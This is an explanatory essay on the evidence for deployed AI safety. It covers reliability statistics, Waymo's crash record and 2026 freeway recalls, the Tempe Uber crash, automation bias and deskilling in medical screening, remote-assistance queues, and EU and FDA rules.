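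The other objection was that the studies should count crashes, which are far more common than deaths. Bishop (2016) suggested this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*. Seat belts and airbags stop most crashes from killing anyone, and driverless cars will still have them. From a graph in the RAND study, Bishop estimated that about a million miles would be enough to show a crash rate at least as good as a human driver's. Counting crashes instead of deaths works if a driverless crash is about as likely to kill someone as a crash with a human driver. That is an assumption about a new kind of driver, although crash data can test part of it.

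### Why testing cannot reach the strictest targets

Software engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that no feasible amount of testing could show that life-critical software meets the failure rates aviation requires. They also rejected a popular workaround, running several independently written programs and combining their outputs by vote. The calculated benefit depends on the programs failing independently, and showing that they do would take as much testing as showing the required failure rate directly.

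Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They started from an engineer who has no prior view about the failure rate λ and treats all values as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the engineer's belief about λ has the density t·e^(−λt). The chance of surviving another s hours is then

∫ e^(−λs) · t·e^(−λt) dλ = t/(t + s)

When s equals t, this probability is one half, so a machine that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of failing in the next year.

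Engineers usually have some evidence of reliability before they start testing, such as a mathematical proof about part of the code or years of experience with a similar product. If this evidence is equivalent to t₀ failure-free hours, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after t failure-free hours of testing is 3/(t₀ + t), so each hour of prior evidence replaces an hour of testing. A carmaker with evidence equivalent to 175 million miles without a death would need only 100 million more to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars' death rate is below that of human drivers.

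It is difficult to decide how much credit to give designers' prior confidence in a system, as an invented example shows. The designers of a flight controller think there is a 10% chance that it has a fault that causes a failure every 10,000 hours, and a 1% chance that it has a subtler fault that causes one every 10 million hours. Otherwise they believe it is perfect. They run 100 copies for six weeks, about 100,000 hours in total, and see no failures. The probability of the first fault falls from 10% to about 1 in 200,000, but the probability of the second stays at about 1%. The second fault alone therefore gives an expected rate of about one failure per billion hours. Whether the controller meets aviation's target depends on the designers' reasons for believing 1% rather than 5%, and no affordable test could settle that.

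Littlewood and Strigini accepted that combining testing with other evidence lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but judged the gain too small for the most critical software. The statistical limits have not changed since. A driverless car has an easier target than an aircraft's flight controls, though, because human drivers crash often enough for a fleet to do measurably better.

### What 50 million miles show

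The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, has independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles and 222 billion human-driven miles in the same places from 2021 to 2024.

| Waymo's crashes per mile | Compared with human drivers |
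|---|---|
| All crashes that a person would report to the police | 68% fewer |
| Crashes with injuries | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with no other vehicle | 85% fewer |
| All reportable crashes in Phoenix | 76% fewer |
| All reportable crashes in Los Angeles | 71% fewer |
| All reportable crashes in San Francisco | 35% fewer |
| All reportable crashes in Austin (small sample) | 4% more |

The researchers had to adjust the crash reports before they could compare driverless cars with human drivers. For most of the period, federal rules required driverless car companies to report even trivial damage, such as a scrape to a car's underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes on public roads, which made up about a quarter of the reports. They then judged whether a reasonable person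 would have called the police about each of the remaining 736 crashes, which involved several companies' cars. For instance, they counted a crash if an airbag had gone off, but not if someone had complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22% qualified, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

If 64 crashes is a 68% reduction, human drivers would have had about 200. Chance could easily have put the Waymo count anywhere between 49 and 82, so the reduction is probably between 59% and 75%, if the researchers classified the crashes correctly. Their judgement matters more than chance, but it would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. Even if they had missed as many reportable Waymo crashes as they found, the reduction would be 36%.

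The figures are also relevant to Bishop's assumption because injury crashes fell by more than crashes in general, which suggests that a Waymo crash is about 40% less likely to injure someone than a human driver's crash. In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), the study's lead author, Eric Teoh, says that the cars have never run off the road into trees.

Waymo's own analysis of its first 56.7 million miles had found 79% fewer injury crashes, and the company welcomed the IIHS study as confirmation. The two analyses support each other's methods, but they are not fully independent, because both use Waymo's mileage figures and Waymo also filed the crash reports on its cars. IIHS could not check its result against other operators because Waymo is the only major robotaxi company that publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis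 show lower crash rates*.

Fifty million miles are too few to compare deaths, because average American drivers would cause only about half a death over that distance. Waymo's later figures, which run to June 2026, cover 271 million miles and show 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious ones than human drivers. That distance is very nearly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock called for ten years earlier. Average drivers would cause about three deaths over it, and about 5% of the time they would cause none by luck.

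Waymo's record includes deaths if one counts every fatal crash involving its cars. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. Nobody could reasonably blame Waymo's software. But human statistics also include crashes involving blameless drivers, so an analyst who excludes such deaths from Waymo's total must exclude them from the human total too. Counting a single death would raise the upper limit on Waymo's rate from 1.1 to about 1.7 per 100 million miles.

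### Compared with whom?

The size of Waymo's advantage depends on the drivers and roads in the comparison. The human average includes people who are drunk, half asleep or looking at a phone. That average is the right benchmark for whether robotaxis make a city's streets safer, as long as their trips replace those of a typical mix of drivers. For a sober, careful person choosing between driving and taking a robotaxi, the better comparison is with other sober, careful drivers, who crash less often than average, so the benefit to that person is smaller than the headline figure.

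Any freeway driving in the human total would instead make Waymo look worse than it should. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*, so passengers' trips in the IIHS study kept to ordinary streets. Drivers crash less often per mile on freeways because there is no cross traffic or turning. Suppose people crash 6 times per million miles on streets and 2 times on freeways, and drive the same distance on both, for an average of 4. A robotaxi that drives only on streets and crashes 4.5 times per million miles would look 12.5% worse than people, although it crashes 25% less often than they do on those streets.

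Despite these doubts, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on the city streets where they have operated. It would take several errors in the same direction to explain away a two-thirds reduction in crashes. This evidence doesn't settle whether the same is true on freeways, and events in 2026 gave Waymo's supporters some reason to worry.

### Cars in closed freeway lanes

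Between April and November, Waymo cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. Waymo's required filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, are the best guide to what happened. The first was NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describe the November filing.

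| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 17 June | Waymo files a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
| 25 June | Freeway service starts again with new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
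| 6 November | Waymo updates the software to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter lanes closed with cones |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall, of 4,488 vehicles, without a final fix |

Potter reports that three of the cars entered an active closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. The next day, another car tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles cited both incidents. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a department spokesperson calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, despite the corrections that followed the May incidents.

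California's order covers both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The order will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on city streets continued.

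The filings do not establish whether these events happened because cars trained on open lanes met closed ones, which would be distribution shift. According to the June report, the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The report's field for the cause is blank, even in the amended version that NHTSA received in July. A car that fails to recognise cones may need more varied training data. That data might not help if the car recognises cones but ranks another hazard as more important, because the fault is then in how it chooses between dangers.

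Another recall that spring shows that detecting a hazard is not always enough. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slowed down but did not stop.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes, so the incidents do not appear in its crash statistics, although a car that drives at speed among road workers could easily kill one. Crash statistics also omit other harms, such as a patient dying in a delayed ambulance. In July the head of NHTSA wrote to the industry about driverless cars that had blocked ambulances and firefighters, Claims Journal reports.

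### Counting encounters instead of miles

Miles are a poor unit for judging how a car handles a rare hazard, because nearly all of them pass without the hazard. Take a hypothetical one that arises once in 100,000 miles. Over 271 million miles the cars would meet it

271,000,000 / 100,000 = 2,710 times

If the cars never failed in 2,710 encounters, the rule of three would limit their failure rate to 3/2,710, or about 1 in 900 encounters. That might be good enough if each failure only dented a bumper. But if each failure killed a road worker, a service that drove 10 billion miles a year would meet the hazard 100,000 times, and the absence of failures so far would not rule out 110 deaths a year. For a hazard that arises once in 10 million miles, there would be only 27 encounters, and even if the cars handled all of them safely, they could still fail one time in ten.

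These limits also assume that the encounters are independent, which is hard to believe given the freeway incidents. All 13 entries in April and May happened on three days, five of them on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. Cars with the same software are likely to respond in the same way to the same row of cones, so a seventh car at a closure adds little evidence to the first six, whether they failed or succeeded. If the 2,710 encounters took place at 271 sites, with ten cars at each, and all ten always did the same thing, the record would contain only 271 independent trials, and the limit would rise to 1 in 90.

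Actual failure rates would be more useful than either limit. The June filing gives the number of cars that entered closed lanes, but not the number that handled a closure properly, so we can't tell whether the 13 failures occurred in 100 encounters or 100,000.

### Evidence that expires

The rule of three assumes that p is the same on every trial, so all n trials have to test the same system under the same conditions. For driverless cars, this assumption fails whenever a company changes the software or starts operating in a new place.

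An update can remove a fault, leave it partly in place or introduce a new one. After the June recall, Waymo updated the software in every affected car. The update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones and slow down in them, but by October cars were entering closed lanes again. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes another fault, in which cars stopped for a school bus and then set off while its red lights were still flashing. In November 2026 NHTSA began to investigate whether the software fix had failed. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

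Throwing away the whole record after each update would be too strict, since most of the code and most of the driving stay the same. But the discount does not have to be large to matter. Imagine a company that drives 20 million miles a month and updates its software every month. If each update leaves old miles worth half of what they were worth before, the total is

20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 40 million miles

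however many years the company keeps driving. In general the total can never exceed 20/(1 − w) million miles, where w is the share of the evidence that survives an update. To reach Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, w would have to be at least 93%. Someone has to justify that figure from knowledge of what changed in the software, which is the same kind of judgement that gave the flight controller's designers their 1%.

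In a new place, the software may be the same but the mix of hazards changes. Waymo's advantage in the IIHS study ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco, so the average is not a reliable guide to a city with snow or frequent floods. Suppose the hypothetical hazard arises once in 5,000 miles in the new city instead of once in 100,000. The clean record that ruled out more than one failure per 90 million miles in the old cities would then rule out only more than one per 4.5 million in the new one. Even this weaker limit assumes that the hazard looks the same in both places and that the cars respond to it equally well.

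A company can partly protect itself by expanding slowly, so that it builds a separate record for each new city or type of road while few people are exposed. Outsiders could follow that record only if companies published their mileage and encounters by place, road type and software version. IIHS says the current federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion, and they cannot be used to calculate a crash rate for operators other than Waymo.

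## Can people take over when the model fails?

Driverless cars owe part of their safety record to people, because a car can send a request for help to remote staff when its software is uncertain what to do. Many medical systems also refer doubtful scans to a radiologist. A handover works only if the system detects the problem in time and the person is paying attention, has the skill to deal with it and is free to do so. If each of these four conditions holds 90% of the time when the ones before it hold, the handover succeeds in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of cases.

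Staff rely on detectors to notice when a model is working outside its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for, and detectors also make mistakes. The National Academies want designers to set a threshold that catches nearly every such case without too many false alarms. This is hard when these cases are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 cases are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the familiar ones. Staff then get 95 real alarms and 4,995 false ones. With about 53 false alarms for every real one, they may stop looking closely.

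### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the car's data and its video of the operator, and described the sequence of events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

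| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detect the woman |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could now be expected to see her |
| About 2 | Last chance to stop in time with full braking |
| 1.2 | The software recognises that a collision is imminent, but holds off braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
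| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

The software kept changing its classification of the woman between vehicle, bicycle and "other". After each change it treated her as a new object and ignored where she had been, so it could not predict her path. By the time it detected the emergency, nobody could have stopped the car in time. The operator could have prevented the crash only by watching the road throughout, which would have given her two to four seconds to react.

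The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but it described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people stop properly monitoring a system that seldom fails. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and she had completed it 73 times. The research the NTSB reviewed shows that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so better software can make the human backup less reliable.

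Uber had also weakened the other protections. About five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely checked the videos. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

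When testing resumed, Uber kept Volvo's automatic braking system on, put two operators in each car and installed cameras that send an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. The cameras and second operator make it more likely that someone is watching the road, but automatic braking is a better backup when a crash is only a second or two away.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

A radiologist has more time than a driver and is already looking at the scan. But a model's answer can influence the radiologist's conclusion, an effect called *automation bias*. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

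| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the 12 mammograms correctly. The news site Diagnostic Imaging points out that the study did not compare these results with those of radiologists working without AI. If the 12 mammograms were harder than the others, some of the drop would have happened even without AI.

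In a 2026 pilot study by Yan Chen and colleagues, ten readers judged 60 mammography cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these cases slightly less. On the 14 healthy cases that the tool wrongly marked, however, readers cleared more patients with AI (39%) than without it (21%).

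A confident miss is therefore especially dangerous, because the model doesn't flag the case as uncertain and the reader becomes less likely to find the cancer. Distribution shift can make such misses more common. Suppose a tool misses 10% of cancers, and using it lowers readers' detection rate for those cancers by 32 percentage points. Overall detection then falls by 3.2 points unless the tool improves detection of the other 90%, and it would take a gain of about 3.6 points there to break even. If a new scanner raises the tool's miss rate to 30%, the required gain rises to almost 14 points.

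In an article from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggests showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reaches its results and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Showing probabilities could backfire after a shift, because an overconfident model's high probabilities would give users more reason to accept its mistakes.

### Skill after regular use of AI

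People may also get worse at a task when a model usually helps them with it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics who used a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After the clinics introduced AI, they used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

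The share of these examinations in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). With AI switched on, the share was 25.3%. A trial that began after AI arrived would measure a gain of 2.9 points from using it, even though the doctors had found adenomas more often before they used AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could explain part of the benefit reported in randomised trials.

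Loss of skill is not the only possible explanation. The study was not randomised, and the clinics performed nearly twice as many examinations in the second period. Poland had suspended a screening programme, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors' workload and mix of patients may therefore have changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of lost skill.

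A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use, and measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
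| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain with AI was statistically significant. They also gained experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation for the different results. When researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any loss may be temporary.

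The Polish situation is closer to an emergency handover, because a doctor who takes over from a failed model will usually have been relying on it until then. Regular practice without AI may not solve the problem, since the Polish doctors had regular days without it and their detection rate still fell.

### When people and AI do better together

The best evidence for combining people and AI comes from breast screening. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to one in which an AI system first scored the risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists then read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. In results published in 2025, the AI procedure found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual one. It needed 44% fewer readings and caused only slightly more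 false alarms.

The trial compared whole procedures, so it could not isolate the reason for the gain. A likely reason is that the AI directed the radiologists' attention to the riskiest mammograms. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so no patient depended on the AI to detect its own mistakes. After a distribution shift, however, the AI might give more cancers low scores. Only one radiologist would then read each of those mammograms, and the low score might falsely reassure that radiologist.

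AI has also helped in colonoscopy, where it raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points in a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials cited by Budzyń and colleagues. The software marks suspicious places on the live video while the doctor examines the bowel, so checking a mark takes little time. The benefit may be smaller in ordinary practice. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, an observational study of about 17,600 examinations, found a detection rate of 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without. The gain came mainly from very small growths, and AI did not improve the detection of advanced adenomas.

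All these studies tested AI as an aid under fairly normal conditions, so they do not show how well people would manage if the AI suddenly stopped working or began to miss many more cases.

### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

When a model declines a case, somebody still has to deal with it. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that used a Google model to find diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Local conditions affected how well the model worked. It rejected many photographs, and those patients then had to travel to see a specialist.

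When the model rejects a poor photograph, which a safety engineer would consider the cautious choice, the patient may lose a day's work and have to travel to another clinic, perhaps to learn that nothing is wrong. Patients who cannot make the journey may go without a diagnosis. The nurses could not simply replace the model, because their ability to assess the photographs varied, as Beede and colleagues report.

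A later Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, covered 7,651 patients at nine sites. The model was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease, and retina specialists checked every photograph as a safety measure. The sites referred 31.5% of patients because of disease, poor eyesight or photographs that the model could not grade. Checking every photograph protects patients from the model's mistakes but saves specialists no reading time. A clinic that adopts a model because it has too few specialists could not keep this safeguard for long.

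### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and stalled Waymo cars blocked streets. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that this is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that staff fell behind, and the delays added to the congestion.

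Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have trouble.

Staffing plans work well when requests for help are independent. If a fleet of cars meets 10,000 difficult situations a day and asks for help in 2% of them, staff can expect about 200 requests, and the total will rarely exceed 240 by chance. But a power cut affects every car in the area, as a new scanner affects every patient at a hospital. Suppose the rate is 20% on one day in a hundred and 2% on the others. The long-run average is only 2.2%, but staff receive 2,000 requests on the bad day.

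A queueing model shows what happens within the day. Assume that:

- the cars meet 3,000 difficult situations an hour and ask for help in 2% of them, which makes 60 requests an hour;
- requests arrive at random, and each takes one person two minutes on average, with the random variation that standard queueing models assume;
- three people are on duty, so together they can handle 90 requests an hour;
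- every car waits until someone answers.

Under these assumptions the average wait is about 53 seconds. If the cars start asking for help in 20% of situations, there are 600 requests an hour, and the backlog after t hours is roughly

(600 − 90) × t = 510t

After one hour, 510 cars are waiting, and the next request will wait 5 hours and 40 minutes. Even if the rate then returns to 2%, staff clear only 30 more requests an hour than they receive, so the backlog lasts another 17 hours. Keeping the average wait below a minute at the higher rate would take 22 people instead of three.

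A real emergency could be worse. If each request took three minutes instead of two, the three people could handle only 60 an hour, leaving no spare capacity even at the normal rate. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, which can cut cars off from the people meant to help them. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some stalled robotaxis blocked others. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is hard if they handle each car separately.

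The rule for when a model should abstain usually assigns a fixed penalty to each abstention. But when requests queue for human review, the harm from adding another depends on how many are already waiting. A threshold that is sensible on a normal day can therefore cause dangerous delays during a distribution shift. Lowering the threshold would shorten the queue, but the model would then make more decisions alone when it is least reliable. Staff under pressure might also approve requests without checking them properly.

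A company can keep extra people on call or limit the size of its fleet, but it also needs a fallback that works when nobody answers. Stopping in the road is a poor fallback if hundreds of cars do it, because they could block ambulances after an earthquake. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said that regulators should demand "some sort of proof" that the cars would handle an earthquake properly.

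During the power cut, Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves, according to the news site Smart Cities Dive. It then began a software update to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. If the update works, the cars will need less help at dark junctions. It will help less in other kinds of emergency, when many cars may again need help at once.

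## What regulators and standards require

Regulators and standards bodies now ask for evidence about most of the known failures of learned models, but they rarely set the minimum performance a model must reach. A company that sells software for reading medical scans may have to explain why its data are suitable for the patients being scanned and how it will detect a decline in performance, but it usually proposes the minimum accuracy itself. For robotaxis, Koopman wanted regulators to demand proof that the vehicles could handle an earthquake.

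The broadest law is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Its main safety duties apply to *high-risk* systems. These include AI for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, and AI in products that need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. Companies do not have to meet these duties yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for sensitive purposes from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

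### Data that match the conditions of use

A model trained only on adults may fail on children. Article 10 of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 10*, as amended in July 2026) requires developers to look for such gaps in their data and work out how to fill them. Training and test data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible for the system's intended purpose, and they must suit the places and people the system will serve. A company that trains on one hospital's scans and sells its product across Europe would have to justify that choice or collect more scans.

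The Act sets no minimum number of hospitals or patients, and no limit on how far the data may differ from conditions in use. The maker also defines the intended purpose, so it can make the duty easier to meet by saying in the instructions that the product is not for use on children. That is reasonable if clinics follow the instructions, but some will not, so Article 9 also requires makers to consider foreseeable misuse.

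Most of the Act does not apply directly to cars and aircraft. The laws for those industries are due to adopt matching requirements later. The July 2026 amendments moved machinery into the same group, and the Commission must write equivalent rules for it that apply by August 2028.

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published more detailed guidance in a concept paper of March 2024, which covers machine learning that assists people or works with them as a team. Developers should describe the operational design domain with measurable parameters, such as altitude and visibility, and show that their data cover the range of each one. Covering each range separately is not enough, because a dataset can do so and still contain no low flights in fog. Developers should also estimate how well the model will perform on new data. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed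 rules on trustworthy AI, which build on this guidance.

Carmakers have three main standards, all voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun blinding a camera. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the maker knows about them. The maker must make the known hazards safe and search for unknown ones until it can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this approach to AI components and their training data. UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), which Koopman helped to write, calls for a safety case for the whole driverless vehicle.

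### Accuracy without a number

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life, and makers must state each system's accuracy in its instructions. *Article 9* adds that makers must test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Setting the metrics in advance stops a company from reporting whichever score looks best after testing.

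It lets a company choose an unhelpful measure. If the maker of the earlier diagnostic model had chosen accuracy, the model would have passed both at the clinic and in screening, despite its many false alarms in screening. A screening programme needs to know the sensitivity and specificity, and how common the disease was among the test patients.

The robustness duty is just as open-ended. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults and to inconsistencies in their surroundings, and makers may use backups or fail-safe plans. The article also requires makers to control feedback loops, in which a system's outputs distort its later inputs. This requirement applies only to systems that keep learning after release, so it would not cover the model in the radiotherapy example, which harmed patients without being retrained.

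*Harmonised standards* are supposed to make these duties more precise. A company that follows one can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management (how a company organises and checks its work), in October 2026. The others are still in development, including EN 18228, which VDE, a German engineering association, links to the Act's risk-management duties.

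Until those standards arrive, companies have to interpret the Act themselves. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, an engineering guide, notes that the Act does not clearly define those three terms. It suggests running software in containers, which keep the computing environment the same from one machine to the next. This prevents some faults, but the patients can still change. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* offers a checklist of yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits. A company could satisfy that item by honestly reporting that its model is right 60% of the time.

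### People who can overrule the model

The European Commission's *Article 14* covers human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the law firm DLA Piper, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, override its output and stop it, among other things. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, according to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

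These duties concern what people are able to do, but people may still fail to do it. The operator in Tempe could have braked but did not do so in time. Awareness is also hard to enforce, because an inspector can check that radiologists attended a course on automation bias but not whether they resist it while reading scans. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address two of the causes of this bias, the system's design and the context of its use. For example, a hospital can undo the effect of a good warning by giving each radiologist too many scans.

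A more direct test would include some wrong suggestions in a radiologist's practice cases and count how many the radiologist catches, as Dratsch and colleagues did. Article 14 doesn't require such a test. It also sets no minimum detection rate or staffing level, so a robotaxi company under a similar rule could comply with three remote staff on a normal day and still have hundreds of cars waiting during a power cut.

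The July 2026 amendments also relaxed the Act's training duty. Companies previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to support that knowledge, but do not have to guarantee any particular level of it.

DLA Piper advises companies to record every override and look for patterns. This takes little effort and can reveal a fault early. A fall in overrides is harder to interpret, because either the model has improved or its users have stopped checking it.

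### Approving an update before it exists

When conditions change, a maker may need to retrain its model. In the United States, a significant change to a medical device normally requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This protects patients from untested updates, but the delay can leave an outdated model in use. Since December 2022, the law has let makers seek advance approval for planned changes through a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

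The process works as follows:

1. The maker describes the specific changes it expects to make.
2. It writes a protocol for each change, covering the new data, the retraining, the tests, the pass marks and the way it will release the update.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device.
5. When the maker later updates the model, it follows the protocol. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without another application. If it fails, the old version stays in use.

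A company might sell software that flags collapsed lungs on adults' X-rays from two makes of scanner. The software's plan allows retraining for a third make, provided that the new version finds at least 92% of collapsed lungs on X-rays from the new scanner and loses no more than one percentage point on the old ones. The retrained version finds 94% and does no worse on the old scanners, so the company can release it. If the company then wants to sell the software for use on children, it would normally need a fresh review, however well the new version scores, because the device is now meant for different patients. It would also normally need a fresh review if it wants the software to clear X-rays that no radiologist will read.

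The protocol also has to account for chance. If the company tests the new version on 200 patients with collapsed lungs, a model with a true detection rate of only 90% will score 92% or more about one time in five. The company can reduce this risk by requiring the score minus its margin of error to be at least 92%. It also needs new test patients for later updates, because reusing the same ones makes the scores less reliable.

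The AI Act has a narrower version of this idea. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, changes that the maker specified and documented at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they do not require a new assessment.

A change control plan suits shifts that the manufacturer can foresee, such as a new scanner. It also depends on somebody noticing that the model needs an update.

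### Checking performance after release

Under Article 72 of the AI Act, makers of high-risk systems will have to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. The original Act required the Commission to set a compulsory template for makers' monitoring plans. The 2026 amendments replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The European Parliament and Council wanted to let makers design monitoring to fit their own organisations. But if every maker uses a different measure, hospitals and regulators will find it hard to compare products.

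In September 2025, the US FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including which measures and data to use and which signs of decline should prompt a response. The request did not create any duties. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release.

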